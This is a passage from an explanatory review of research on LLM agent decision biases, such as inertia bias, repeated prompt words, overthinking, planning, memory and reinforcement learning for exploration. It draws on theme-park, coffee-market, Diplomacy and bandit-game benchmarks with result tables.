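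Every model in the June tests also ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, which may have made Haiku more likely to drift. But most of the other models had no idle days under the same restriction.

### Judging one's own actions

The content of an agent's history may matter as much as its length. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge the results of an action differently when they took the action themselves. They studied web-search agents, which write a query, read short summaries of the results, and then either open a page or try another query.

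The team collected real Google results and kept only the examples on which three human reviewers agreed. In 245 of them, the summaries were clearly irrelevant, so the right choice was to search again. In another 209, at least one page was worth opening.

Each model saw the same search results both in a conversation showing that it had run the search itself and as information from outside. When the right choice was to search again, nearly all the models did about 15% to 30% better when the results were presented as outside information. Zhang and colleagues call this difference inertia bias, meaning that a model becomes less objective about the results of its own earlier choices. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two that waited most in the theme park.

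The two versions also differed in format, because only one contained a search command from the model. Models may have learned in training that opening a page usually follows a search, so the command could make them more likely to open one even if they had no bias toward their own query. A third version, in which another agent had run the search, would help separate these explanations.

To reduce the bias, Zhang and colleagues gave the decision to a separate step that saw the task and the search results but not the agent's full history. They also added a check of the final answer. This check rewrites the agent's reasoning as a chain of short steps and judges each one separately. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require tools and web searches, GPT-4o got the following results:

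| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both changes | 102 (61.8%) |
| Without the separate search decision | 98 (59.4%) |
| Without the answer check | 94 (57.0%) |

The separate search decision added only four correct answers, which could easily be chance. The results measure answer accuracy, not how often the agent stuck with a bad search, so they are only indirect evidence that the repair reduced inertia bias. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make this choice well, and it showed almost no difference between the two versions of the original test.

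Inertia bias could help explain why GPT-5 kept adding roller coasters while its park's attendance swung from day to day. It doesn't fit Sonnet's habit of selling a ride right after building it, because an agent that tends to stick with its own choices would keep the ride. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the bias occurs in every kind of agent, and they haven't tested it in games.

### Repeated words in the prompt

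Mentioning an action often in a prompt can also make an agent more likely to choose it. Some harnesses provide "skills", which are written instructions for common tasks. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeating a word in these instructions.

The researchers used 165 decisions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. For each decision, they chose an action that was relevant to the task but wrong at that moment, such as opening the microwave too early. They then wrote versions of the skill that all had the same number of words but contained the word "microwave" zero, one, two, four or eight times. The situation and the correct action stayed the same.

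When a word was repeated more often in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B gave the wrong action a higher probability relative to the other options. Replacing that word greatly reduced this preference, while replacing a different word that appeared equally often made little difference, so the effect came from the specific word rather than from repetition or editing in general. The effect resembles frequency bias, the tendency to copy the most common action in the prompt, except that the repetition was in the instructions rather than in a record of past actions.

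The effect was much weaker when the model received the same instructions as an image. Yang and colleagues also compared text and images on complete tasks in ALFWorld and two other environments. The table gives the average success rate across the three environments.

| Model | No skill | Skill as text | Skill as image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.3% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
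| Gemma 4 31B | 41.0% | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 56.3% | 58.6% |

Text raised success by 7 to 24 percentage points over having no skill, and images raised it by at most 3.4 points more than text. The instructions therefore helped substantially, even if repeated words caused the whole difference between text and images.

The theme-park harness also repeats words, because its game state has a separate entry for every ride. If a park has ten roller coasters, each state contains the coaster's name at least ten times, and a prompt with the current state and five earlier ones could contain it about 60 times. This repetition might encourage an agent to build another coaster, but nobody has tested the effect in the game. The entries also show how many coasters the park has, so an agent could just as well conclude that it has enough.

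### How the prompt describes the game

The same history can lead to different choices depending on how the harness describes it. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tests this in a game where agents repeatedly choose a route, and a route gets slower as more agents take it. In equilibrium, no agent can save time by being the only one to switch routes.

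The team varied how much the agents learned about one another's choices, whether they saw their payoffs or their regret (what they lost by not choosing better), and whether they received the full history or a summary. Agents came closer to equilibrium and changed their behaviour less erratically when they received a summary instead of the full history, regret instead of payoffs, and limited information about the others' choices.

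The theme park's accounts never show the income lost by waiting. The routing results suggest that showing it might reduce waiting, although the two games are very different. Someone would also have to estimate the lost income, for example by running copies of the game.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did test adding a picture of the park to its description in the prompt. In easy mode, the average final value fell for all three models they tested (GPT-5, Sonnet and Qwen3-VL) on all three layouts. They concluded that the picture caused more confusion than it resolved.

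Their medium-mode results don't show the same harm. With the picture, the average final value rose in five of the nine combinations of model and layout and fell in four. GPT-5's average on one layout rose from $79,194 to $137,227. Each average covers only three games, so the picture's effect in the longer game is unclear.

The manual had a clearer effect on GPT-5. Without it, GPT-5's score fell from 8.80% to 2.90% of the human ceiling in easy mode, and from 4.44% to 3.52% in medium mode. The drop in medium mode is small compared with the variation between games.

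### Amount of reasoning

Models can also spend too much time thinking and too little acting. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron and colleagues studied 4,018 trajectories of agents fixing real software bugs. They describe three patterns:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning but makes little progress.
- With rogue actions, it issues several actions at once without waiting to see the result of each.
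- In premature disengagement, it ends the task because it predicts success or failure, without checking.

A language model scored each trajectory from 0 to 10, giving higher scores to agents that relied more on their own reasoning and less on feedback from the software. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of human experts. Agents with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, and reasoning models tended to score higher than other models.

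This correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, because a difficult bug could lead an agent both to think longer and to fail. A lower reasoning setting also isn't necessarily better. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of bugs at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%, at 57% of the cost of one high-effort run.

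Sonnet's decision to give up on its theme park resembles premature disengagement. Sonnet predicted that the park couldn't grow and stopped testing that prediction. More thinking wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Sonnet lacked the evidence that another attempt would have provided.

The November version of CoffeeBench is a more direct test, because Sugiura and colleagues ran each model at its highest and lowest reasoning effort in the same market. Six of the eight models earned less at low effort, but the drops for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were each less than $400, too small to rule out chance.

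Revenue and profit margins help show what changed. The margin here is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold.

| Model | Revenue, highest effort | Revenue, lowest effort | Margin, highest effort | Margin, lowest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $35,560 | $13,738 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $45,778 | $24,522 | 40% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $37,276 | $18,130 | 24% | 18% |
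| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $28,272 | $6,810 | 29% | 34% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $22,823 | $24,370 | 28% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | $24,872 | $16,926 | 23% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $32,338 | $15,273 | 18% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $23,125 | $31,568 | 8% | 23% |

Low effort mostly reduced how much the models sold rather than how much they earned on each dollar of sales. Five of the eight models had higher margins at low effort. Haiku 5.5, for example, kept a larger share of its revenue but sold so little that it made a loss.

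Low effort can also change how an agent does its work. GPT-6 Astra took 45% fewer actions at low effort but needed 717 calls to the model instead of 396. It probably relied less on scripts that carry out many actions at once.

These results are compatible with the overthinking study by Cuadron and colleagues, which measured whether agents reasoned when they should have been gathering feedback, whereas CoffeeBench's effort setting controls how much a model may think overall. Most models used the extra thinking to trade more.

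### Which effects have researchers tested?

Researchers found several of these effects by changing one part of the prompt or harness. Models judged search results differently when the conversation presented the search as their own, favoured actions that the instructions mentioned more often, and chose different routes when they received the history in a different form. But none of these experiments used a long management game.

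The clearest evidence from a long management game comes from CoffeeBench, where the reasoning-effort setting changed how much most of the models did. In Diplomacy, changing the wording of the instructions also changed how often Mistral-Small held its units.

The other explanations for behaviour in the theme park and the coffee market are still guesses. Each of them suggests a fairly simple test:

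| Suspected cause | Behaviour it might explain | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| A long prompt | Sonnet 4.5's formatting failures and the waits that followed | Replace the practice notes with irrelevant text of the same length |
| A five-turn memory | Grok 4's switching between research topics | Repeat the games with a 30-turn memory |
| Worry about tokens | Haiku 4.5's idle drift | Restart from day 25 with the token count hidden |
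| Attachment to earlier choices | GPT-5's repeated roller coasters | Describe the park as another manager's work |
| Repeated item names | GPT-5's repeated roller coasters | Write "10 roller coasters" once instead of listing each one |

### Different models in the same harness

The harness can't be the whole cause of these biases, because different models behaved differently in the same harness. In the theme park, GPT-5 hardly ever waited, while Sonnet and Gemini waited very often. In the June coffee market, five of the six models other than Haiku 4.5 had no idle days.

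In November, Sugiura and colleagues also changed the harness. They ran seven models at high effort in both Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, two programs that let a model control a computer terminal. The table gives each model's average income over three 90-day runs.

| Player | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $17,009 | $15,925 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,486 | $14,369 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $12,194 | $5,577 |
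| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,720 | $3,559 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,144 | $2,471 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1,215 | $2,644 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$33 | −$210 |
| Rule-following firm | $1,907 | $3,163 |

Income depended much more on the model than on the program. In Terminus-2, the best and worst models differed by about $17,000 in average income, whereas switching programs changed the average by less than $1,500 for six of the seven models. Most of the differences between programs could be chance, since even the firm that followed fixed rules earned $1,256 more in one set of runs than in the other.

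Opus 5.5 may be the exception, since it earned more than twice as much in Terminus-2. But its income there varied so widely (standard deviation $7,715) that three runs are too few to tell whether the program caused the difference.

The two programs differ mainly in how the model writes its commands, so comparing them gives little evidence about larger changes, such as a much shorter memory. The comparison also doesn't include idle days. A harness could make every model wait more by a similar amount, and comparing models within one harness wouldn't show this. Researchers would need to run the same models with different memories and prompts and count their avoidable waits.

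## What makes agents choose better?

Researchers have raised agents' scores by rewording the prompt, handing some decisions to fixed rules, letting the agent look ahead, giving it practice and training the model. But an agent's score can rise while its bias remains. For example, an agent that waits as often as before can still earn more if its rides are in better places. Only some of the studies measured the agents' habits as well as their scores.

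### Prompts that push for action

In Diplomacy, more aggressive prompts cut Mistral-Small's hold orders by more than half. Move orders also succeeded more often with each rewrite of the prompt, and the success rate of Mistral-Small's support orders rose by 18% with the last rewrite.

Duffy and colleagues also tested smaller changes to the prompt by having Devstral-Small replay one phase of a game many times. This takes about 1/80 of the tokens needed for whole games. Devstral gave more successful orders when the prompt ended with a short list of all possible moves, explained support orders with 12 examples, and left out the record of earlier orders. The three changes worked best together.

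The list of moves contained nothing new, because the longer description of the board already included them, so it probably helped by making the options easier to find. Duffy and colleagues removed the earlier orders because they had noticed them influencing the models' new ones, which suggests that the models were partly copying themselves. But this test measured only whether orders succeeded, so it can't show whether Devstral held less or used a wider range of moves.

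Duffy and colleagues report no harm from prompting models to attack. However, their opponents were mostly small models, and a stronger player might take advantage of supply centres that an attacking model leaves unguarded. Similar prompts did cause harm in other tasks. GPT-5.4 mini changed more code that already worked when told to edit, and OLMo lost reward by exploring when the options' names were accurate.

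A prompt against waiting should therefore help some theme-park agents more than others. GPT-5 hardly ever waited, so it has little to gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited far too often but also sold new rides too quickly, and a general prompt to act more might make the selling worse. The theme-park study did not test such a prompt.

### Rules that take over part of the choice

A developer can also take a decision away from the model, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did when they used a rule to choose the building sites in the theme park. The table gives the average scores in easy mode, as a percentage of the human ceiling.

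| Model | Model chooses the location | Rule chooses the location |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.28% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.36% | 0.52% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.29% | 0.74% |

All four models did better with the rule on two of the three layouts and worse on the third, which has a long, winding path. The rule favours tiles close to existing buildings. If it measures closeness in a straight line, it could place rides next to each other that are a long walk apart for guests. GPT-5 also made this mistake on the third layout.

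The rule broke up the clusters of identical rides that the models, especially GPT-5, tended to build. It controlled where the rides stood but not which rides the agent bought, so spreading ten roller coasters across a park would leave item concentration the same. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues don't report whether the models also bought a wider range of rides when the rule placed them.

The simplified PPO system relied even more on rules, learning only what to do and what to buy. It used the same placement rule, always charged the highest ticket price, and ordered stock equal to twice the previous day's number of guests. It trained for up to 100 million game days, equal to two million easy-mode games.

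This system scored 7.83% in easy mode, compared with 0.50% for the version that had to learn every detail itself. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that version did worse because one bad detail can ruin a good action. For example, if it builds a good ride but sets the ticket price to zero, the ride earns nothing, and the system may learn to avoid the ride instead of the price.

The simplified system's results also varied much less than GPT-5's. On the layout where both did best in dollars, its parks ended at $184,590 on average with a standard deviation of $18,637, compared with $168,727 and $117,429 for GPT-5.

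The PPO system used a placement rule, so it is fairer to compare it with language models that used the same rule than with the models alone. With the rule, GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as PPO, even though it had no practice and set its own prices and stock. Sonnet still scored lower than PPO, so bad locations can't explain its whole shortfall. Its waiting, purchases, prices or stock could explain the rest. The study doesn't report how often the PPO system waited or how varied its purchases were, so we can't tell from its score whether it shared these biases.

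### Looking ahead

A planner lets the model choose the action but tests several options before the agent commits to one. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a planner in which GPT-5 Nano simulated five four-day runs each morning and took the first action of the best one. For each simulated day, the model proposed an action and a simulator worked out the result. If the action was illegal, the model proposed another. Because the agent planned again every morning, each real day required at least 20 simulated ones.

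With a perfect simulator, GPT-5 Nano's score rose from 0.29% to 0.96% in easy mode and from 0.44% to 1.60% in medium mode. In medium mode, this small model outscored Sonnet, which had no planner (1.06%). On one medium layout, GPT-5 Nano's parks were worth more on average than GPT-5's ($93,305 against $79,194), but they were worth much less on the other two.

With the planning, a medium game took more than six hours instead of 42 minutes, and its cost rose from $0.27 to $8.09. That was still cheaper than a game by Sonnet, at $12.19.

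The carousel from the recorded game state shows how planning could reduce waiting. Judged by the next day's value, buying a second one looks $36 worse than waiting. After four days, however, the ride would have earned back its resale loss and put the park ahead by

4 × 49 − 85 = 111 dollars.

An agent would wait if it looked one day ahead but build if it looked four days ahead. Even when it looks four days ahead, though, it will wait if all five of its imagined runs begin with a wait. For the planner, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report only scores, so it isn't clear that GPT-5 Nano waited less. Some of the gain in score may have come from catching illegal moves before the agent made them.

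A real business has no perfect simulator, so the team also tried a learned one called WALL-E, in which a language model predicts the next day from five similar examples and rules learned from earlier play. GPT-5 Nano's easy-mode score fell from 0.29% to 0.06%, and on every layout its parks ended up worth less than $700 on average. Each game cost $7.22 instead of $0.13.

The failure makes sense because guests behave partly at random, and an error on the first imagined day carries over to the next three. Picking the best of five forecasts can make this worse, because a forecast that is far too optimistic will look like the best one and the agent will follow it. The result with the perfect simulator shows what better prediction might achieve, but WALL-E's predictions fell far short of that accuracy.

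### Practice and memory

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave five models limited practice in a sandbox, which human players of the theme-park game can also use. Each model had 100 ordinary days, plus free commands that undo a day, fill the park's account, unlock research or switch layouts. On every turn, the model wrote one or two sentences on what it had learned. All these notes then went into its prompt for the scored games.

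| Model | Easy, no practice | Easy, with practice | Medium, no practice | Medium, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80% | 8.70% | 4.44% | 6.52% |
| Grok 4 | 2.82% | 1.37% | 0.44% | 0.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.28% | 0.44% | 1.06% | 0.70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82% | 0.63% | 0.52% | 0.42% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.29% | 0.10% | 0.44% | 0.09% |

Eight of the ten averages fell. Many notes repeated the manual, recorded numbers from a single day or were wrong about cause and effect. Others covered items that the agents never came close to affording in the scored games. The notes also lengthened the prompt, which probably triggered Sonnet's formatting failures and the waits that followed.

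GPT-5 in medium mode is the most convincing exception. Its average score rose on all three layouts, whereas Grok 4's rose on two and fell on one. GPT-5 also researched more widely after practice. In one game it built a green roller coaster and a green Ferris wheel, and no other agent reached the green tier. But scores varied so much between games that the gain could be due to chance.

A more careful kind of memory helped in a much simpler game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had GPT-5 nano play tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, so the best possible result was a draw. Their system, REAPER, is designed to avoid crediting or blaming the wrong move. After each game, the model reviews every move and records separately whether it was sound at the time and whether it affected the result, so a good move in a lost game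 can still count as good.

After every 20 games, the model also turns these reviews into a short set of general rules. It merges overlapping rules and drops those that new games contradict. Before each move, REAPER shows the model the current rules and its reviews of similar positions.

After 100 practice games, the agent drew 86.8% of its test games. With a simpler memory, which gave every move in a game the same credit, it drew 81.8%. With reviews but not the general rules, it drew 82.6%, so most of the gain over the simpler memory appeared only when the rules were added. Memory doesn't always help. When Rada and Lisý adapted an earlier memory system with few changes, the agent drew no games, mostly because it made illegal moves or gave answers that the software couldn't read.

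The theme-park notes often credited the wrong action and accumulated without being corrected. REAPER avoids both problems. It also had 100 complete games to learn from, whereas the sandbox's 100 days amount to one medium-mode game.

Moves are much easier to judge in tic-tac-toe, where nothing is random and a game ends within nine moves. Rada and Lisý measured draws and also the share of optimal moves, which reflects individual choices in a way that a final score does not. But tic-tac-toe has no wait action and nothing to buy, so it is unknown whether REAPER would reduce waiting or lead an agent to buy a wider range of things.

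### Training a model to explore

All the remedies described above leave the model itself unchanged. Schmied and colleagues, who had found that small Gemma 2 models settle on one button too early, tried to correct this with reinforcement learning.

The model played 16 bandit games at a time, each lasting 50 turns. On every turn it wrote out its reasoning and chose a button. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the reasoning and choices that had led to higher rewards. Answers without a valid choice lost five points. The games came from a pool of 512 with different payouts, so the model couldn't memorise which button was best. The team trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions this way, with 30,000 updates each.

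Regret fell for both models. Schmied and colleagues also measured what share of the available buttons the 2B model tried. With ten buttons, this share rose by about 12 percentage points, from roughly 40%. But it had fallen after the first 10,000 updates and rose only later, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that training made the model try fewer buttons.

Training also reduced copying. When a history repeated one button up to ten times, the 2B model chose that button 70% of the time before training and 35% after. Copying remained common when the history contained many more repetitions.

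According to the paper's abstract, training also narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The evidence for this is weaker, since the paper reports the gap only for the 27B model before training.

Written reasoning was essential. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained 2B model with it. With the reasoning limit doubled to 512 tokens, the trained 2B model did about as well as the trained 9B model.

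The same method worked in tic-tac-toe, where it raised the 2B model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The average reached only 0.45 when the prompt didn't list the legal moves. A plain list of available moves also helped in Diplomacy.

### Which aids to exploration work best?

Even after training, the 2B model tried only about half of the ten buttons. Schmied and colleagues therefore compared seven ways to encourage exploration:

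| Aid | How it works |
|---|---|
| Try everything first | The agent has to press each button once before it chooses freely |
| Random choices | One press in ten is random |
| Shuffled labels | The software swaps the buttons' names in the history every turn |
| Summary | The prompt adds each button's number of presses and average reward |
| Self-correction | The model sees its first answer and can revise it |
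| Several answers | The model answers 16 times, and the software combines the answers |
| Exploration bonus | During training, pressing an untried button earns one extra point |

Trying every button first improved results the most. With this aid, the untrained 27B model came close to UCB. The model could evidently choose well once it had some information about every button, so its main weakness was collecting that information. This may not hold in harder tasks, because Harris and Slivkins found that language models were also poor at using data they already had.

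Forcing an agent to try every option guarantees full coverage, but it doesn't change what the agent would do on its own. Adding an exploration bonus to training does change the agent's own choices. It raised the model's coverage from 50% to 70% and lowered its regret compared with ordinary training. The bonus of one point was a strong incentive, since the buttons' average payouts were between 0 and 1.

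Both aids would need changes for the theme park. Trying all nine items available at the start of medium mode would take nine of the 100 days, and one day's result can be mostly noise. An agent given a bonus for new purchases might also learn to buy useless items, because the theme park has many more bad options than a set of buttons that all give some reward.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B model on 32,000 games played by UCB, and it learned to do about as well as UCB. This training requires examples of good play. The theme park has no rule like UCB to provide them, but the moves of its best human players could be used instead.

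### Better scores from greedier play

Training can also raise rewards while making a model more likely to abandon the best option. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit games with five buttons. They used three rewards for reinforcement learning: the button's actual payout, a score for how close the chosen button's true average payout was to the best button's, and a point for choosing the same button as UCB. They also trained a model to imitate UCB's written calculations.

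The table shows results for the model with 7 billion parameters, over 64 games of 300 turns. A greedy choice is the button with the highest average so far. The last column gives the share of games in which the player never pressed the best button in the second half.

| Player | Average reward | Greedy choices | Best button abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on payouts | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
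| Trained on closeness to the best | 1.01 | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| Trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Always greedy after trying each button | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |

Every kind of training raised the average reward, but every trained model also abandoned the best button in some games, which the untrained model never did. The highest rate was six games out of 64 (9.4%). UCB abandoned the best button in three games, so the difference between six and three could be chance, but the difference between six and the untrained model's zero is less likely to be.

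Gemma and Qwen started with opposite problems, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those from Gemma, where training increased exploration. Before training, Gemma tried too few buttons, while Qwen, which saw a summary of each button's results, chose greedily on only about two thirds of turns and so kept pressing buttons that looked worse. Training moved both models towards choices with higher average rewards. The studies also measured different things, since a model can try every button early on and still give up on the best one later.

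The model trained to match UCB shows how this can happen. Its written reasoning usually contained a formula that looked like UCB's but left out the number of turns played. In the version of UCB that served as its teacher, the bonus for a button is

0.5 × √(ln t ÷ n),

where t is the number of turns so far and n the number of times the player has pressed that button. The model's version was

0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) ÷ n).

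Suppose a player has pressed a button only twice. UCB's bonus for it grows from 0.70 on turn 50 to 0.84 on turn 300, so the player eventually tries the button again. The model's formula gives a bonus of 0.37 on both turns, so two unlucky presses can be enough to rule out the best button for the rest of the game. Chen and colleagues explain that UCB nearly always makes the greedy choice late in a game, so the model could earn most of its points by doing the same.
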